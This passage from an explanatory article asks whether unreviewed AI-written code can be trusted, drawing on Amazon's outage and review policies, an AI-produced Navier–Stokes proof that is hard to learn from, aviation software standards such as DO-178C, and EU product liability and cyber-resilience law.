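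Amazon's last denial may be compatible with the 90-day measures. The company denied introducing new approval rules for engineers who use AI tools, while the reported measures applied to every change to certain systems, whether or not the engineer had used AI. Amazon has an interest in defending its AI tools, but it says the Financial Times corrected some of its first report.

Nothing public shows that unread AI-written code caused any of these outages. If the internal documents are right, the largest one happened because a change bypassed an existing check at Amazon. In the incident that did involve AI, a person acted on a plausible but false answer. Amazon attributes that damage to systems that let a user's error spread too far, rather than to AI. Limiting how far a fault can spread helps whether or not anyone has understood the code.

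Amazon doesn't seem to have concluded that people must read all code. In October 2026 it revised its guideline for software engineers. Terkowitz (2026), in *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*, says that the outcome matters most, not which tools engineers use. Bishop (2026), in *Amazon rewrites its software engineering playbook*, says the guideline now emphasizes results for customers over the amount of AI use. Two weeks after the announcement, Amazon released the emulator that no one on the team had reviewed. Having two reviewers for the checkout and none for a testing tool is reasonable if the amount of checking depends on how much damage a fault could do.

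### A proof that is hard to learn from

Mathematicians have faced a similar question about trusting work they don't understand. In September 2026 OpenAI released a 166-page solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for fluid flow. About 10,000 AI agents had worked on it for 88 hours. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reports that mathematicians believe the proof is correct, partly because of computer checking, but have so far learned very little from it.

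James Maynard, a mathematician at Oxford, said it had been very difficult to get any human understanding from the proof. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University complained that the paper doesn't explain which parts are important and which are routine, or how its ideas connect to other work. He thought the paper could still help the field after serious rewriting.

Here the proof could be checked without being understood, and the loss was large because mathematicians wanted to know more than whether the result was true. Tristan Buckmaster, who had been working on the same problem, told NPR that deeper insight into the equations would probably give researchers new tools for understanding fluids. A company that wants a fast kernel usually needs only the kernel. But a program that people must extend for years is more like the proof, since they will need to know which parts matter and why.

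According to Scientific American, the problem's official specification also differs from the problem as many experts imagine it. OpenAI solved the official version, but its method relies on forcing, a push from outside the fluid, which the experts' version does not include.

### What aviation requires

Engineers whose software could kill people have long had to produce evidence that it is safe. In aviation, they usually follow a standard called DO-178C, which regulators in the United States and Europe accept as a way to show that aircraft software meets their rules. It sets five levels, from A, for software whose failure could cause a crash, to E, for software whose failure would not affect safety. Four of its requirements are particularly difficult or revealing when applied to a program that nobody can explain.

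Traceability means that engineers must link each requirement to the code that implements it, and each piece of code back to a requirement. At levels A to C, they must also write low-level requirements, which are detailed enough for a programmer to write the code without further information. Someone could write these requirements for Massalin's sign function, even for the instruction that matters only because it changes the carry flag, but engineers can't write them for a kernel they can't follow line by line. An AI system could write them, but people would still have to check them.

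**Structural coverage.** The tests, which engineers derive from the requirements, must also exercise the code thoroughly. At level A, they have to show that every condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Suppose a program gives a warning if the aircraft is low and either its landing gear or its flaps are up. There are eight combinations of the three conditions, but four tests are enough:

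| Test | Low | Gear up | Flaps up | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| 2 | no | yes | no | no |
| 3 | yes | no | no | no |
| 4 | yes | no | yes | yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in height, tests 1 and 3 only in the landing gear, and tests 3 and 4 only in the flaps. A program that nobody has explained can meet this requirement, sometimes too easily. The sign function has no branches, so a single test with the input 5 runs all of it. Full coverage therefore does not show whether the function handles negative numbers. Programs found by search often avoid branches, so the choice of test inputs matters more for them than coverage does.

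For the most critical software, someone other than the developer has to carry out many of the checks, including confirming that the source code is accurate and matches the low-level requirements. A person can't honestly confirm this for code they don't understand. The standard allows a tool to replace the person if it does an equivalent job, but then the tool itself needs scrutiny.

If a team uses a tool to replace some of the required work and doesn't check the tool's output, it has to qualify the tool, which means showing that it is reliable enough. For a tool that writes level A software, the evidence is nearly as demanding as for the aircraft software itself. It is hard to see how anyone could produce that evidence for a language model with billions of learned numbers. But a team that fully checks the code doesn't have to qualify the tool that wrote it. AI can therefore write aircraft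 software under the existing standard if the code gets the same checks as a person's.

Aviation doesn't fully accept the compiler argument even for compilers. Teams usually test the compiled program against the requirements instead of qualifying the compiler. At level A, they must also verify any machine code the compiler adds that they can't trace to the source code.

A supplement called DO-333 lets teams use mathematical proofs in place of some reviews and tests. This may be the most promising route for an unexplained program, because a small proof checker is much easier to qualify than a language model. The team would still need precise requirements and tests on the actual hardware.

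### Regulators and legal responsibility

Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) argues that unreviewed code reverses how people assign responsibility for software, and that existing regulations aren't prepared for it. With ordinary review, at least two people can say why they thought a change was safe. At a company like StrongDM, where people don't review the code, they can defend only the specifications, the scenarios and the decision to release the program.

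The warning fits technical standards better than it fits product law. DO-178C dates from 2011 and doesn't treat AI-written code as a separate category. American and European aviation regulators have since published guidance on AI, but it mostly covers AI that runs inside an aircraft, not AI that helped write ordinary software. The EU's AI Act also regulates AI systems, and a sorting function doesn't normally become one just because a model wrote it. In 2024 the French and German cybersecurity agencies did address AI-written code, warning that AI coding assistants don't replace experienced developers and telling developers to check the generated code.

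Two new EU laws hold manufacturers responsible for a product regardless of who or what wrote its code. The Cyber Resilience Act covers most hardware and software that can connect to a device or network, though cars, medical devices and certified aircraft equipment have their own rules. Most of its duties apply from December 11, 2027. Manufacturers will have to assess security risks, take care when including third-party components, sell products without known exploitable vulnerabilities, test and review security regularly, and fix vulnerabilities for a support period that is normally at least five years. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

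None of this requires a person to read the code. But a team that doesn't understand its own product would have difficulty meeting the law's reporting duties, which start earlier, on September 11, 2026. A manufacturer that learns that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability has 24 hours to send an early warning and 72 hours to send a fuller notification. Within 14 days of having a fix or other remedy, it must send a final report describing the vulnerability, its severity and its impact.

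The new Product Liability Directive covers compensation for people harmed by products. It applies to products that go on sale after December 9, 2026, and explicitly includes software, except free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. Claimants can recover losses from death, injury, damage to their property, and the loss of data not used for professional purposes. They must show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A company therefore can't avoid liability by proving that it followed good practice or that an AI system wrote the faulty part.

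Suppose a heating controller runs AI-written code that nobody can explain, and it overheats and starts a fire. The owner couldn't easily prove what went wrong. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court must presume that the product was defective, that the defect caused the fire, or both, as long as the owner shows this is likely. The manufacturer can then try to prove otherwise, which is hard if its own engineers don't understand the code.

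Manufacturers have a defence if scientific and technical knowledge at the time was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect, although EU countries can restrict this defence. The standard is objective, so it isn't enough that the company's own engineers couldn't understand the program. The defence fails if an available test or proof would have exposed the defect.
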